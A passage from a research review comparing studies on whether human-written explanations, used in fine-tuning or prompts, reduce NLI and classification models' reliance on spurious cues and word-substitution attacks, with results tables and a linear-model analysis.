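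The benefit over labels alone is less certain. BART-large's gain of 2.04 points is about seven of the 333 pairs, and a 95% confidence interval from only five runs is roughly −0.5 to 4.6 points.

On HANS, T5-large showed the opposite result. Shuffled explanations raised its accuracy by 3.02 points, while true explanations lowered it by 1.13. But these changes are hard to interpret because, with labels alone, all four models scored between 50% and 53%, close to chance.

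### Explaining the right answer or the wrong ones

ECQA has several kinds of explanation for each question. For a question about where you would get a dog if you didn't have one, the positive explanation is that pet stores sell animals. The negative explanation gives reasons against the other options, such as that dogs in a park are strays and a rug is a floor covering. A third kind combines the two in one paragraph. The table shows the effect of each on hard commonsense questions, again with 1,000 training examples. Most of the changes have standard errors of 1 to 2 points.

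| Model | Labels only | Positive | Negative | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART-base | 33.6 | +1.4 | −2.5 | +0.3 |
| GPT-2 medium | 29.2 | +0.9 | +0.8 | +2.1 |
| BART-large | 49.0 | +2.2 | −3.7 | −1.7 |
| T5-large | 61.5 | +2.0 | −1.3 | +1.6 |

Positive explanations worked best for three of the four models. Ross and colleagues suggest that explanations help more when they are closer to the topic of the correct answer. The results for GPT-2 medium don't support this, since the combined explanations helped that model most.

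Length is another possible reason. Positive explanations average 29 tokens, compared with 60 for negative and 62 for combined ones. The researchers tried to rule length out by cutting negative and combined explanations to 96 tokens, the maximum they had used for positive ones. But that limit leaves most explanations of about 60 tokens unchanged, so the cut versions would still have been much longer on average than the positive ones.

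The gap between easy and hard questions can mislead because it can narrow even when accuracy falls on both. For BART-large, the combined explanations narrowed the gap by 2.4 points but lowered accuracy on the hard questions, so accuracy on the easy ones must have fallen even further.

### Planting a cue by selection

Ludan and colleagues controlled the cue themselves. They used four tasks with human-written explanations, each with two possible answers. CREAK asks whether a claim is true, ComVE asks which of two sentences makes more sense, and SBIC asks whether a social media post is offensive. For NLI, they reduced the three e-SNLI labels to "entailment" and "not entailment". The experiment went as follows:

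1. Choose a feature that has nothing to do with the answer. The four main ones were above-median length, a first verb in the present tense, a plural first noun, and membership in one of two clusters into which a program had sorted the inputs. A reader would be unlikely to notice the last one.
2. Select 500 training examples with one label that all have the feature, and 500 with the other label that all lack it. The text itself stays unchanged, but the feature now predicts the label perfectly.
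3. Train one copy of the model to output the label and another to output the explanation followed by the label.
4. Test both on 500 ordinary examples, where the feature no longer gives the answer away.
5. Train both kinds again on 1,000 ordinary examples to see what they score without a planted cue.

The researchers also measured the correlation between the model's answers and the cue on the test set. This correlation is 1 if the model always follows the cue and close to 0 if its answers are unrelated to the cue. The table gives average accuracy over the four cues for the largest GPT-3 model, Davinci, which Ludan and colleagues list at 175 billion parameters.

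| Task | No cue: labels | No cue: explanations | Planted cue: labels | Planted cue: explanations | Correlation: labels | Correlation: explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ComVE | 97.0 | 95.6 | 91.9 | 91.7 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| CREAK | 84.2 | 85.0 | 69.1 | 79.1 | 0.54 | 0.23 |
| NLI | 91.6 | 89.2 | 71.4 | 84.4 | 0.49 | 0.18 |
| SBIC | 79.0 | 75.0 | 67.9 | 70.4 | 0.36 | 0.16 |

Explanations helped most where training on labels alone had left GPT-3 heavily dependent on the cue. The label-only model's correlation with the cue averaged 0.47 in settings where explanations raised accuracy and 0.13 in settings where they lowered it. On ComVE, GPT-3 relied little on the cues even without explanations, so explanations had little room to help.

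The SBIC correlations are unreliable. Their averages don't match the results for individual cues. For sentence length, Ludan and colleagues give the explanation-trained model's correlation as 0.670 in one table and 0.166 in another. They also report no spread over repeated runs, and some of their scores vary a lot. For example, the label-only model's NLI accuracy with the present-tense cue is 76.0% in the main results and 85.8% in a later comparison.

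Ludan and colleagues tried one more cue for each task, with mixed results. When a female word such as "woman" in the premise predicted entailment, explanations raised accuracy from 55.8% to 86.6%. When mentioning a username predicted that a post was offensive, explanations lowered accuracy from 42.6% to 38.3%, and the correlation with the cue was still 0.915. The paper opens with a username cue to illustrate how explanations help, but in the experiment explanations barely reduced reliance on it. Accuracy also fell slightly on the extra cues for CREAK and ComVE.

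Giving the model a few examples without the cue can also help. When the researchers put ten ordinary NLI examples in the prompt for the versions of GPT-3 trained only on labels, average accuracy rose from 71.4% to 79.8%. With explanations added to those examples, it rose only to 74.4%.

### Who writes the explanation, and whether it fits

Model-written explanations provided most of the benefit of human-written ones. Ludan and colleagues gave GPT-3 ten examples with human explanations, then had it explain further examples, given their correct, human-assigned labels. They added each new explanation to the pool from which they drew examples for the next prompt. Training on these explanations raised accuracy over training on labels alone by 8.3 points on CREAK and 10.1 on NLI, compared with 10.0 and 13.1 for human explanations.

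The researchers also replaced each training example's explanation with one from another example with the same label. Across three of the cues, accuracy on CREAK averaged 68.1% with labels alone, 72.6% with these mismatched explanations and 79.7% with the right ones. On NLI the figures were 75.4%, 76.6% and 84.3%. Averaged over the two datasets, mismatched explanations gave a little over a quarter of the full gain.

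Ross and colleagues found that shuffled explanations usually hurt, but their control isn't equivalent to the one Ludan and colleagues used. Ludan and colleagues swapped explanations only between examples with the same label, so the mismatched text could still teach the model how explanations for that label tend to sound. They suggest instead that writing irrelevant text might distract the model from the cue, but they didn't test this.

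The average correlation between the model's answers and the cue was lowest with mismatched explanations, but this doesn't show that the model relied less on cues. With the cluster cue, the correlation was negative (−0.43 on CREAK and −0.30 on NLI), so the model tended to answer against the cue. A model that does this still depends on the cue, but the negative values offset the positive ones for the other cues and lower the average.

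### Smaller models

Ludan and colleagues repeated the main experiment with six smaller models. The table shows averages over the four tasks, with the result for labels alone before each arrow and the result with explanations after it.

| Model | Parameters | Accuracy, no cue | Accuracy, planted cue | Correlation with cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART-base | 110 million | 68.7 → 47.8 | 55.4 → 49.2 | 0.66 → 0.50 |
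| T5-base | 220 million | 71.9 → 53.0 | 62.0 → 49.7 | 0.49 → 0.31 |
| OPT | 1.3 billion | 79.1 → 73.7 | 61.7 → 62.2 | 0.49 → 0.30 |
| GPT-3 Ada | 2.7 billion | 79.7 → 66.5 | 56.0 → 57.8 | 0.73 → 0.61 |
| GPT-3 Babbage | 6.7 billion | 83.2 → 76.8 | 58.7 → 63.8 | 0.68 → 0.51 |
| GPT-3 Curie | 13 billion | 86.4 → 81.3 | 64.6 → 73.1 | 0.56 → 0.33 |
| GPT-3 Davinci | 175 billion | 88.0 → 86.2 | 75.2 → 81.5 | 0.38 → 0.17 |

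The correlation with the cue fell for every model, but this was no real improvement for the two smallest. Their accuracy with explanations was about 50%, which is what guessing would give on these tasks, and a model that answers almost at random doesn't follow the cue even though it hasn't learned the task.

Among the GPT-3 models, the accuracy gain from explanations when a cue was planted grew from 1.8 points for Ada to 8.4 for Curie, then fell to 6.3 for Davinci. Davinci was less affected by the cues than Curie even without explanations, so it had less to gain. Explanations also reduced its accuracy the least when there was no cue. Ludan and colleagues think larger models benefit more because they write better explanations.

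### Why both results can be right

Cue strength is the best-tested reason for the difference. Ludan and colleagues varied how closely the cluster cue matched the NLI label and trained Davinci on either 1,000 or 4,000 examples. The table gives Davinci's accuracy when trained on labels alone and the change in points when trained with explanations.

| Correlation between cue and label | 1,000 examples: labels only | 1,000 examples: change with explanations | 4,000 examples: labels only | 4,000 examples: change with explanations |
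|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 91.4 | −4.6 | 94.4 | −4.6 |
| 0.6 | 85.8 | −3.0 | 90.8 | −0.2 |
| 0.8 | 84.2 | +2.8 | 88.4 | +1.4 |
| 0.9 | 81.0 | +5.8 | 83.2 | +7.8 |
| 1.0 | 61.4 | +18.4 | 58.8 | +28.8 |

Explanations lowered accuracy when the correlation was 0.6 or less and raised it when the correlation was 0.8 or more. Most single-word cues in natural data are weak by this measure, because each word appears in few examples. If a word occurred in 1% of NLI pairs and all of those pairs were contradictions, its correlation with that label would be only about 0.14. The cues Ross and colleagues studied may therefore mostly fall in the range where explanations didn't help Davinci. However, a natural dataset contains thousands of weak cues that a model can combine, and Ludan and colleagues tested only one cue at a time.

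The amount of data had opposite effects in the two studies. In Ross and colleagues' experiments, more examples often turned the benefit of explanations into a loss. In the other study, going from 1,000 to 4,000 examples increased the benefit from 18.4 to 28.8 points with a perfect planted cue. The benefit also grew with the present-tense cue on ComVE and SBIC, the tasks where explanations had helped least. With more examples, the label-only model's accuracy fell from 93.6% to 81.6% on ComVE and from 78.6% to 65.4% on SBIC, while the model trained with explanations ended at 94.8% and 77.0%.

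This makes sense if explanations mainly provide information that the labels lack. When a cue always predicts the label, every additional label confirms it, and only the explanation shows that something else matters. In natural data, the cue gives the wrong answer in many of the additional examples, so a model can learn from labels alone not to rely on it. *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026) starts from the same problem but describes the intended rule once for the whole task instead of explaining each example. No experiment has tested this account by varying cue strength across the full range of data sizes that Ross and colleagues used.

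Model size also matters, since in both studies explanations usually worked better for larger models within a family. But size can't fully explain why the studies' results differ, because they differ even for the same model. With 1,000 ordinary NLI examples, explanations raised BART-base's accuracy by 0.2 points in Ross and colleagues' experiment but lowered it from 85.6% to 46.2% in Ludan and colleagues' experiment.

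The output format may explain much of that difference. Ludan and colleagues put the explanation before the label, so a small model that writes a bad explanation must then base its answer on it. Ross and colleagues put the label first and also kept a label-only copy of each example. Neither study reversed the order while keeping everything else fixed, so these studies don't show how format affects reliance on cues.

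### Larger models with natural cues

A third experiment suggests that large models can benefit even if the cues are natural and the label comes first. In *Prompting for explanations improves Adversarial NLI*, Kavumba, Brassard and colleagues (2023) trained T5-3B (3 billion parameters) and T0 (11 billion) on a third of the e-SNLI training data and a third of ANLI. In the table, CAD means pairs with edits to either sentence, and the last two columns are two of the three kinds of HANS pairs.

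| Model and training | e-SNLI | SNLI-hard | CAD | HANS: subsequence | HANS: constituent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-3B, labels only | 91.7 | 84.0 | 79.3 | 46.3 | 38.6 |
| T5-3B, explanations | 95.1 | 89.7 | 88.3 | 30.3 | 17.1 |
| T0, labels only | 91.0 | 83.0 | 77.2 | 20.5 | 24.3 |
| T0, explanations | 91.9 | 84.5 | 78.3 | 37.9 | 53.9 |

With explanations, T5-3B and T0 both improved on SNLI-hard and CAD, though T0 only slightly. On HANS, explanations hurt T5-3B and helped T0, and Kavumba and colleagues don't know why. Their training set was far larger than those with which Ross and colleagues saw losses, so more data doesn't always make explanations harmful. Larger models may account for the different results, but the training data and output wording also differed.

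Kavumba and colleagues then tested T0 with only the hypothesis, so any accuracy above chance would have to come from cues. The version trained only on labels got 63.7% right, while the version trained with explanations got 33.1%, about chance. They conclude that the second version hadn't learned to use the cues, but that is probably too strong. In the main results, T0 trained with explanations still scored 7.4 points lower on SNLI-hard than on e-SNLI, while the label-only version scored 8.0 points lower. Some of this gap may be due to harder pairs, but it would probably have shrunk more if explanations had removed the model's reliance on cues.

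Their test with meaningless explanations is less informative than Ross and colleagues' shuffled control. T0's accuracy was 91.6% when trained with real explanations, 88.4% with none and 0% with random words. Guessing would give 33%, so the model trained on random words had probably stopped producing usable labels.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

No one appears to have directly replicated either Ross and colleagues' or Ludan and colleagues' experiment with current models. In the closest follow-up, *Self-Rationalization in the Wild*, Yang, Glockner and colleagues (2025) trained T5-large and OLMo-7B to output a label followed by an explanation. They tested the models on 19 unfamiliar datasets, including HANS, but compared them only with other self-rationalizing models, so the results show how well such models perform but not how much the explanations contribute.

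OLMo-7B had an F1 of 51.7 on HANS after training on 128 e-SNLI examples per label, and T5-large had 58.2 after training on all of e-SNLI. OLMo-7B's F1 rose to 65.9 when its 128 examples per label came from e-FEVER, a fact-checking dataset with explanations written by GPT-3. Its average over all 19 datasets was also higher with e-FEVER (63.2, against 55.7 with e-SNLI). This fits Ludan and colleagues' finding that models can learn from machine-written explanations, but the two training sets also differ in their inputs and labels.

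Other recent experiments study spurious cues in newer kinds of training but don't use human explanations. In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) planted cues in mathematics, instruction-following and document-based questions. They compared ordinary fine-tuning with two methods that learn from preferences between answers. Stronger cues often made the models worse, and none of the three methods was consistently best.

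*From Shortcuts to Reasoning* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a model to reason in writing about what other people believe, on data with an easy shortcut. The logical consistency of its written reasoning, as rated by another language model, fell from 4.5 to 1.0 out of 10. The model had learned to reach the answer through the shortcut, which didn't require sound reasoning. Training on human explanations is different because the loss penalizes the model for writing anything other than the human explanation.

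Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) go further in *Mitigating Shortcut Reasoning in Language Models*, claiming that training models to write out their reasoning fails to prevent shortcuts because it doesn't identify the examples that encourage them. Ludan and colleagues' results conflict with this as a general claim. Their method didn't identify the cue or the examples that taught it, yet it raised Davinci's accuracy on NLI with the cluster cue from 70.6% to 89.2%, the same as its score without a planted cue.

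## Does it help if the explanation comes before the answer?

A classifier that reads only a written explanation can be somewhat harder to mislead than one that reads the sentences being explained. Koulakos, Lymperaiou and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Enhancing adversarial robustness in Natural Language Inference using explanations*, using attacks that replace words with close substitutes. Their BERT-based version got 2 to 8 percentage points more of the attacked NLI pairs right than an ordinary BERT classifier, but it still got most of them wrong and was 3.4 points less accurate on unaltered pairs. Large language models also often do better when they write reasons before answering, but the experiments showing this changed only the prompt, not the model's weights.

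### Where the explanation goes

Suppose the premise is "A Land Rover is being driven across a river" and the hypothesis is "A vehicle is crossing a river". The label is entailment, and the explanation is "Land Rover is a vehicle". With x for the sentence pair, e for the explanation and y for the label, a system can produce e and y in three ways:

- Label first, p(y | x) · p(e | x, y). The model reads the pair, writes "entailment" and then writes that a Land Rover is a vehicle.
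- Explanation first, p(e | x) · p(y | x, e). The model reads the pair, writes that a Land Rover is a vehicle and then writes "entailment".
- Pipeline, p(e | x) · p(y | e). One model reads the pair and writes that a Land Rover is a vehicle. A second model reads only that sentence and outputs "entailment".

When the model writes the label first, training on explanations can affect the label only by changing the model's weights. When it writes the explanation first, it predicts the label from both the explanation and the sentence pair, so whether the label is right can depend on how good the explanation is. Misleading text in the sentence pair can still affect the label directly.

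Only the pipeline keeps that text away from the model that predicts the label, much as a select-then-predict model does. The drawback is that its classifier can't compare the explanation with the original sentences.

### A classifier that never sees the sentences

Koulakos and colleagues fine-tuned both parts of such a pipeline on e-SNLI. In the generator, an encoder such as BERT read the sentence pair and GPT-2 wrote the explanation. The classifier, BERT-base, was trained on human explanations but received the generator's explanations at test time. The baseline was a single BERT-base model that read the sentence pair.

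Given human explanations, the classifier was 97.5% accurate, compared with 90.1% for the baseline. The wording of an explanation often reveals the label, which makes this result less impressive than it looks. "X is Y" usually goes with entailment, "X is not Y" with contradiction and "X is not necessarily Y" with neutral. The annotator had already made the inference, so the classifier mostly had to recognize the form of the sentence. In the full pipeline, the generator has to make the inference, and accuracy was only 85.2% to 88.0%, depending on the encoder.

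The two attacks, TextFooler and BERT-Attack, replace words in the premise or hypothesis to try to change the label while keeping the meaning. Koulakos and colleagues applied them to the whole pipeline, so the attacker could change the generator's input and see the effect on the final label, but couldn't edit the explanation itself. The table gives accuracy in percent under the stronger of two settings for each attack.

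| Attack and target | Baseline | Pipeline: BERT | Pipeline: RoBERTa | Pipeline: ALBERT | Pipeline: DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.1 | 86.7 | 88.0 | 85.5 | 85.2 |
| TextFooler, premise | 24.9 | 27.8 | 28.7 | 24.2 | 24.1 |
| TextFooler, hypothesis | 10.3 | 13.9 | 16.3 | 12.7 | 11.8 |
| BERT-Attack, premise | 14.8 | 22.5 | 22.2 | 19.0 | 20.0 |
| BERT-Attack, hypothesis | 4.9 | 11.7 | 12.5 | 10.2 | 9.6 |

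The pipeline with a BERT encoder beat the baseline by 2.0 to 7.8 points in every test. But it does worse on clean pairs, so it is more accurate overall only if the attacker alters more than about 31% of the inputs in the most favourable test, or 63% in the least favourable.

With ALBERT or DistilBERT, two smaller relatives of BERT, the pipeline got fewer pairs right than the baseline when TextFooler attacked the premise. The attack succeeded slightly less often against the ALBERT pipeline than against the baseline (71.7% vs. 72.2%), but that pipeline got fewer pairs right before the attack.

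These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the explanation, because the pipeline is also larger. With a BERT encoder it has about 344 million parameters, while the baseline has 110 million. Koulakos and colleagues didn't test a generator trained to write only the label, which would show how much of the gain comes from the extra network. The attacks also look for words that affect the classifier's confidence, and these may be harder to find in a pipeline, where the confidence can't change unless the explanation does.

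Koulakos and colleagues conclude that better explanations make the pipeline more robust. They rated the explanations themselves and judged 76% of the BERT generator's and 77% of the RoBERTa generator's to be correct, against 73% for the other two generators. The BERT and RoBERTa generators also did best under attack. This is weak evidence, because there are only four generators and they also differ in size and pretraining.

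### When the explanation passes the attack on

An explanation filters out an attack completely if the generator writes the same sentence it would have written for the original pair. The classifier then receives the same input and gives the same answer. Different wording is harmless too, as long as it still points to the right label. But the generator reads the altered text in full, and it often copies the new word into its explanation:

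| Change | Explanation before | Explanation after | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premise: "man" to "fella", "advertisement" to "ad" | "An advertisement is an ad" | "An old fella is not a man" | Entailment → contradiction |
| Hypothesis: "walks" to "strolls" | "Poses and walks are not the same" | "Strolls is another way to say poses" | Contradiction → entailment |
| Hypothesis: "young" to "youthful" | "Not all women are young" | "A woman with a green headscarf and a very big grin is youthful" | Neutral → entailment |

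In these cases the generator makes the error, not the classifier, because "An old fella is not a man" does describe a contradiction.

Attacks on the hypothesis hurt both the pipeline and the baseline more than attacks on the premise did. Koulakos and colleagues suggest this is because the hypothesis is shorter, so a changed word there may no longer match anything in the premise, while many words in the premise have no bearing on the hypothesis. If so, the filter should work best on details that the explanation can leave out, which are unlikely to include the word whose meaning decides the label.

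The published examples of successful resistance don't show whether this happens. In one, an attack changed "couple" to "pair" in a premise about a couple walking hand in hand. The baseline switched from entailment to neutral, but the pipeline kept the right label. Koulakos and colleagues show only the explanation for the original premise, so readers can't tell whether the generator left out "pair" or treated it as equivalent to "couple".

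A model should not always resist changes to its input. When BERT-Attack changed "ocean waves" to "the waves", the generator wrote that the family was "not necessarily at the beach", which is reasonable because lakes have waves too.

None of these attacks inserts a sentence. A short explanation could easily leave out an unrelated inserted sentence, but one that resembles the claim is a greater risk. In the earlier example, the passage supports "Jennifer Lopez was married", and the inserted sentence is "Jason Bourne was unmarried". If the generator wrote "Unmarried is the opposite of married", the classifier would receive a contradiction and nothing to indicate that "unmarried" described someone else. A model that also received the passage might at least detect the different name. Rationalizers trained on human marks tend to select such sentences, and training a generator only on clean pairs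 wouldn't teach it to leave them out either.

### An explanation after the label can help too

Kavumba and colleagues call their method explanation prompting, but they fine-tuned the model's weights. The model learns to write "Yes" or "No", then the label, then "because" and the explanation. Since the explanation comes after the label, the gains can't come from the model using the explanation to work out the label.

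Those gains also appeared in models much smaller than T5-3B and T0. The table gives accuracy with labels alone, then with explanations, averaged over three runs.

| Model | Parameters | SNLI-hard | CAD | HANS: subsequence | HANS: constituent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-small | 60 million | 68.5 → 82.2 | 66.3 → 81.1 | 2.2 → 0.0 | 2.5 → 0.0 |
| BART-base | 125 million | 78.1 → 84.3 | 71.3 → 81.3 | 43.2 → 54.1 | 34.7 → 51.9 |
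| BART-large | 400 million | 81.5 → 84.9 | 75.7 → 82.3 | 27.3 → 63.7 | 22.4 → 63.8 |
| T5-large | 770 million | 82.1 → 88.7 | 77.1 → 87.3 | 35.6 → 27.6 | 19.6 → 9.9 |

All four models improved on SNLI-hard and CAD. On these two kinds of HANS pairs, both BART models improved and both T5 models got worse, as T5-3B did. Ludan and colleagues found that BART-base fell to about chance when it had to write the explanation first, but they also used far less training data.

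Kavumba and colleagues trained T0 on 20,000 e-SNLI pairs with and without the opening "Yes" or "No" that comes before the label. The opening word raised accuracy from 87.2% to 88.4% without explanations and from 90.9% to 91.6% with them. Adding an explanation after the label raised accuracy more, by 3.7 points without the opening word and 3.2 points with it. But a yes or no contains much less information than an explanation, so this doesn't show that explanations work better after the label than before it.

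Kavumba and colleagues attribute the gains to explanations weakening the link between cue words and labels. They report that the association between "frowning" and "contradiction" fell from 0.1 to about 0 when the outputs included explanations. But they measured this in the training set, where "frowning" appears with the same labels whether or not an explanation follows. The fall probably reflects how they counted and isn't evidence about what the model learned.

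### Explanations as examples in a prompt

In-context learning leaves the weights unchanged. The prompt contains a few solved examples, and the model continues the pattern on a new input. If adding explanations to the prompt helps, this shows that the model can use them in context, but not that fine-tuning on them would make it more robust.

He, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Using Natural Language Explanations to Improve Robustness of In-context Learning*, gave five language models eight solved examples each. Some prompts contained only labels, while others added explanations so that the model also wrote one before its answer. The explanations came either from people or from ChatGPT (GPT-3.5-turbo), which had seen one human explanation for each label as an example. The table gives accuracy over four draws of examples. The averages cover 12 test sets, most designed to mislead models.

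| Model | Average: labels only | Average: human | Average: ChatGPT | HANS: labels only | HANS: human | HANS: ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 50.3 | 53.5 | 57.1 | 54.0 | 56.0 | 58.2 |
| Zephyr 7B | 59.8 | 59.3 | 65.5 | 71.0 | 64.3 | 77.4 |
| Vicuna 30B | 61.4 | 59.8 | 65.4 | 69.4 | 62.9 | 74.5 |
| Llama 2 70B | 60.3 | 57.7 | 63.6 | 65.7 | 65.2 | 73.3 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 62.4 | 66.2 | 69.7 | 72.4 | 71.0 | 76.0 |

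Human explanations raised the average for only two of the five models and lowered accuracy on HANS for four. But they improved all five models on ordinary SNLI pairs, by 0.2 to 6.1 points. ChatGPT's explanations raised the average for every model, by 3.3 to 7.3 points.

He et al. attribute this to copying. When given human explanations, models often repeated the input instead of explaining it. For the premise "None of them supported her" and the hypothesis "One of them supported her", Zephyr wrote, "If none of them supported her, then one of them did not support her." Such an explanation can't filter anything out of the input, because it copies the input.

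When given ChatGPT's explanations, Zephyr copied less, but what it wrote was not always an explanation. For another pair, it wrote that the hypothesis was "a direct result of the premise, and the label assigned is entailment". A model that does this has chosen the label before giving any real reason, even though the text meant as an explanation comes first.

The human patterns may have helped mainly by keeping ChatGPT's explanations short. Without them, ChatGPT wrote longer explanations, with which Mistral averaged only 46.4%. When He and colleagues asked for shorter ones, Mistral's average rose to 56.2%, close to the 57.1% with human patterns. Zephyr's average rose from 58.1% to 62.3%, compared with 65.5% with the patterns. The content of the explanations also mattered. GPT-3.5-turbo did worse with explanations attached to the wrong examples than with no explanations at all.

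The closest thing to an inserted-text attack in these tests is a set of NLI pairs with nonsense phrases added to the premises. He and colleagues combine this set with tests of negation, word overlap and spelling errors. On the combined set, ChatGPT's explanations raised accuracy for all five models, by 4.3 to 11.2 points, while human explanations raised it for two models and lowered it for three. The combined score doesn't show how well any model ignored the nonsense phrases.

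### Explaining every possible label

A model that writes one explanation before answering can commit to an answer too early. In *Exploring Explanations Improves the Robustness of In-Context Learning*, Honda and Oka (2025) had models argue for every label, then choose the one with the best argument. For an NLI pair, the model writes one explanation each for entailment, neutral and contradiction. GPT-4o wrote the explanations in the eight examples, again following one human pattern per label.

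The table shows GPT-4o's accuracy over four draws of examples. The ANLI score is an average of its three parts. In PAWS, the model judges whether two sentences with nearly the same words mean the same thing. Honda and Oka ran the last prompt only on ANLI.

| Prompt | SNLI | HANS | Combined stress tests | ANLI | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 91.0 | 88.1 | 78.3 | 64.4 | 65.2 |
| One explanation | 90.0 | 86.4 | 81.5 | 68.2 | 63.8 |
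| An explanation for every label | 90.3 | 88.9 | 82.4 | 70.9 | 70.9 |
| Labels only, with "Let's think step by step" | – | – | – | 68.8 | – |

Across five models, explaining every possible label outperformed both labels alone and single explanations on six to eight of the eight adversarial test sets. It often lowered accuracy on data similar to the examples in the prompt. Compared with labels alone, accuracy on SNLI fell from 89.8% to 82.7% for Gemini 1.5 Pro and from 85.5% to 80.5% for Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model. The method also requires more output. GPT-4o wrote about 120 tokens per SNLI pair, compared with 37 for a single explanation and 3 for a label.

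Honda and Oka read GPT-4o's answers on the first part of ANLI to see how the new prompt changed them. With a single explanation, the model often answered "neutral" because the premise didn't state something outright, even when a simple inference would have settled it. The two prompts produced different answers on 42 pairs. In 24 of these, GPT-4o answered "neutral" with the single-explanation prompt and gave another label with the new one. The reverse happened in 14. When it reasoned more, GPT-4o also used facts from outside the premise, such as information about a film director, and some of these led to wrong answers.

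The step-by-step result is the most informative about order. The prompt gave GPT-4o labelled examples without explanations and told it to reason before answering. On ANLI, it scored 68.8%, about the same as with an explanation in every example (68.2%) and better than with labels alone (64.4%). Writing reasons first evidently helped, while reading single explanations in the examples added little or nothing. Examples did matter for the more elaborate method, in which the model considers why each label could be correct. When Honda and Oka only told GPT-4o to do this, it often failed to do so and scored 68.5%.

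This is a modest result for human rationales. The prompts that worked best in both experiments drew on only three human explanations for NLI, which served as patterns for machine-written ones. Neither experiment tested the same explanations after the label, so neither measured the advantage of putting them first.

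## What decides whether a set of human rationales helps?

Human rationales should in theory help when they contain information that the labels don't and training pushes the model to use it, but it is hard to tell in advance which rationales will do this. The usual measure of their quality is sufficiency, meaning whether the marked words alone are enough to predict the label. *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2025) compared four models on 14 versions of six tasks and found that sufficiency did not reliably predict where training on rationales would improve the results. Much of this research also measures only ordinary accuracy, which is indirect evidence about robustness.

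### Why a model would use a spurious cue

Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, study a simple linear model with two features. Feature x₁ causes the label y. Feature x₂ doesn't, but both features depend on a hidden common cause z:

x₁ = b·z + u₁

x₂ = c·z + u₂

y = a·x₁ + u₃

Here a, b and c are constants, while z and the u terms are independent normal random variables with mean 0. In film reviews, x₁ might stand for words of praise and x₂ for the word "horror". Production quality could be the hidden cause if horror films in the training data tend to be cheaply made.

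With enough data, a least-squares regression of y on both features gives x₁ a weight of a and x₂ a weight of 0. The cue does no harm, because it adds nothing to what x₁ already reveals about y. The result changes if the model observes x₁ only with a random error of variance s²:

β₁ = a·D / (D + s²·V)

β₂ = a·b·c·σz²·s² / (D + s²·V)

The variances of z, u₁ and u₂ are σz², σ₁² and σ₂². The variance of x₂ is V = c²σz² + σ₂², and D = σz²(b²σ₂² + c²σ₁²) + σ₁²σ₂². If a, b, c and the variances of z, u₁ and u₂ all equal 1, then D = 3 and V = 2.

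| Error variance s² | Weight on x₁ | Weight on x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Approaching infinity | 0 | 0.50 |

Using the cue makes sense as long as the data stay the same, because it partly makes up for the error in x₁. With s² = 1 and the variance of u₃ also 1, the two-feature model has a mean squared error of 1.60, compared with 1.67 for the best model that uses only x₁. But if c changes from 1 to −1 in new data, the two-feature model's error rises to 1.92, while the x₁-only model's error stays at 1.67.

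A rationale could help by identifying x₁, so that training can reduce the weight on x₂, for example by adding noise to x₂. In the example with s² = 1, noise of variance 1 lowers the weight on x₂ from 0.20 to 0.125 and raises the weight on x₁ from 0.60 to 0.625.

Kaushik and colleagues also analyse the case where the label causes x₁, for example when a reviewer's opinion determines the words they write. The regression then gives x₂ some weight even if x₁ has no error. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) uses a similar model to argue that a model couldn't separate the two kinds of feature even with unlimited ordinary data.

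The argument is weakest where it applies this model to text, because a classifier receives the exact words of a review, so its input has no measurement error. Kaushik and colleagues suggest that a network's imperfect internal representation of those words has an effect similar to such error, but they acknowledge that the analogy is speculative.

### Replacing marked or unmarked words with noise

If the words people mark behave like x₁, replacing them with noise during training should reduce accuracy most on unfamiliar data. Replacing the unmarked words should reduce it less there and might even increase it. Kaushik and colleagues tested this by replacing words with random ones in about 1,700 film reviews used for training. The marked words were those that people had changed to reverse a review's sentiment. The table gives accuracy, averaged over five runs, for a support vector machine (SVM)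 and BERT.

| Test data | SVM: no noise | SVM: marked words replaced | SVM: unmarked words replaced | BERT: no noise | BERT: marked words replaced | BERT: unmarked words replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, same source | 87.8 | 76.7 | 78.0 | 87.4 | 69.0 | 71.3 |
| Edited film reviews | 51.8 | 17.1 | 74.3 | 82.2 | 31.8 | 81.0 |
| Amazon reviews | 73.2 | 46.5 | 76.9 | 76.2 | 56.1 | 61.8 |
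| Yelp reviews | 79.9 | 51.5 | 81.4 | 83.7 | 52.3 | 70.1 |
| Tweets | 62.5 | 50.1 | 66.4 | 76.4 | 52.6 | 58.7 |

As the theory predicts, removing the unmarked words made the SVM do worse on familiar reviews but better on all the others. An SVM trained without the marked words got only 17.1% of the edited reviews right, so it was mostly relying on words that the editors had left alone. The edited reviews are again the closest test of spurious cues, but this test favours the theory because the training marks came from the same kind of editing.

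BERT depended more on the unmarked words, and replacing all of them lowered its accuracy on every test set. Replacing only 10% of them raised its accuracy on Yelp from 83.7% to 85.4%, but replacing 10% of the words that a gradient-based method rated most influential raised it to 88.3%. The smaller gain is therefore poor evidence that the unmarked words were misleading. Herrewijnen and colleagues found that steering attention toward random words also often helped.

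Kaushik and colleagues repeated the experiment using Zaidan and colleagues' highlighted film reviews and Longformer, a BERT-like model for long texts. Accuracy on Yelp fell from 88.6% to 62.2% without the marked words and to 84.7% without the unmarked ones. The paper's discussion calls the second change a gain of 3.9 points, but its table shows a 3.9-point loss.

In the main NLI experiment, annotators often marked more words than they left unmarked, so replacing the marked words destroyed more of the text. A second experiment used pairs with similar numbers of marked and unmarked words. BERT's accuracy on MNLI fell from 74.1% to 54.6% without the marked words and to 61.9% without the unmarked ones. With only two labels, guessing would give about 50%. The marked words mattered more, but the unmarked words also contained information useful on unfamiliar data.

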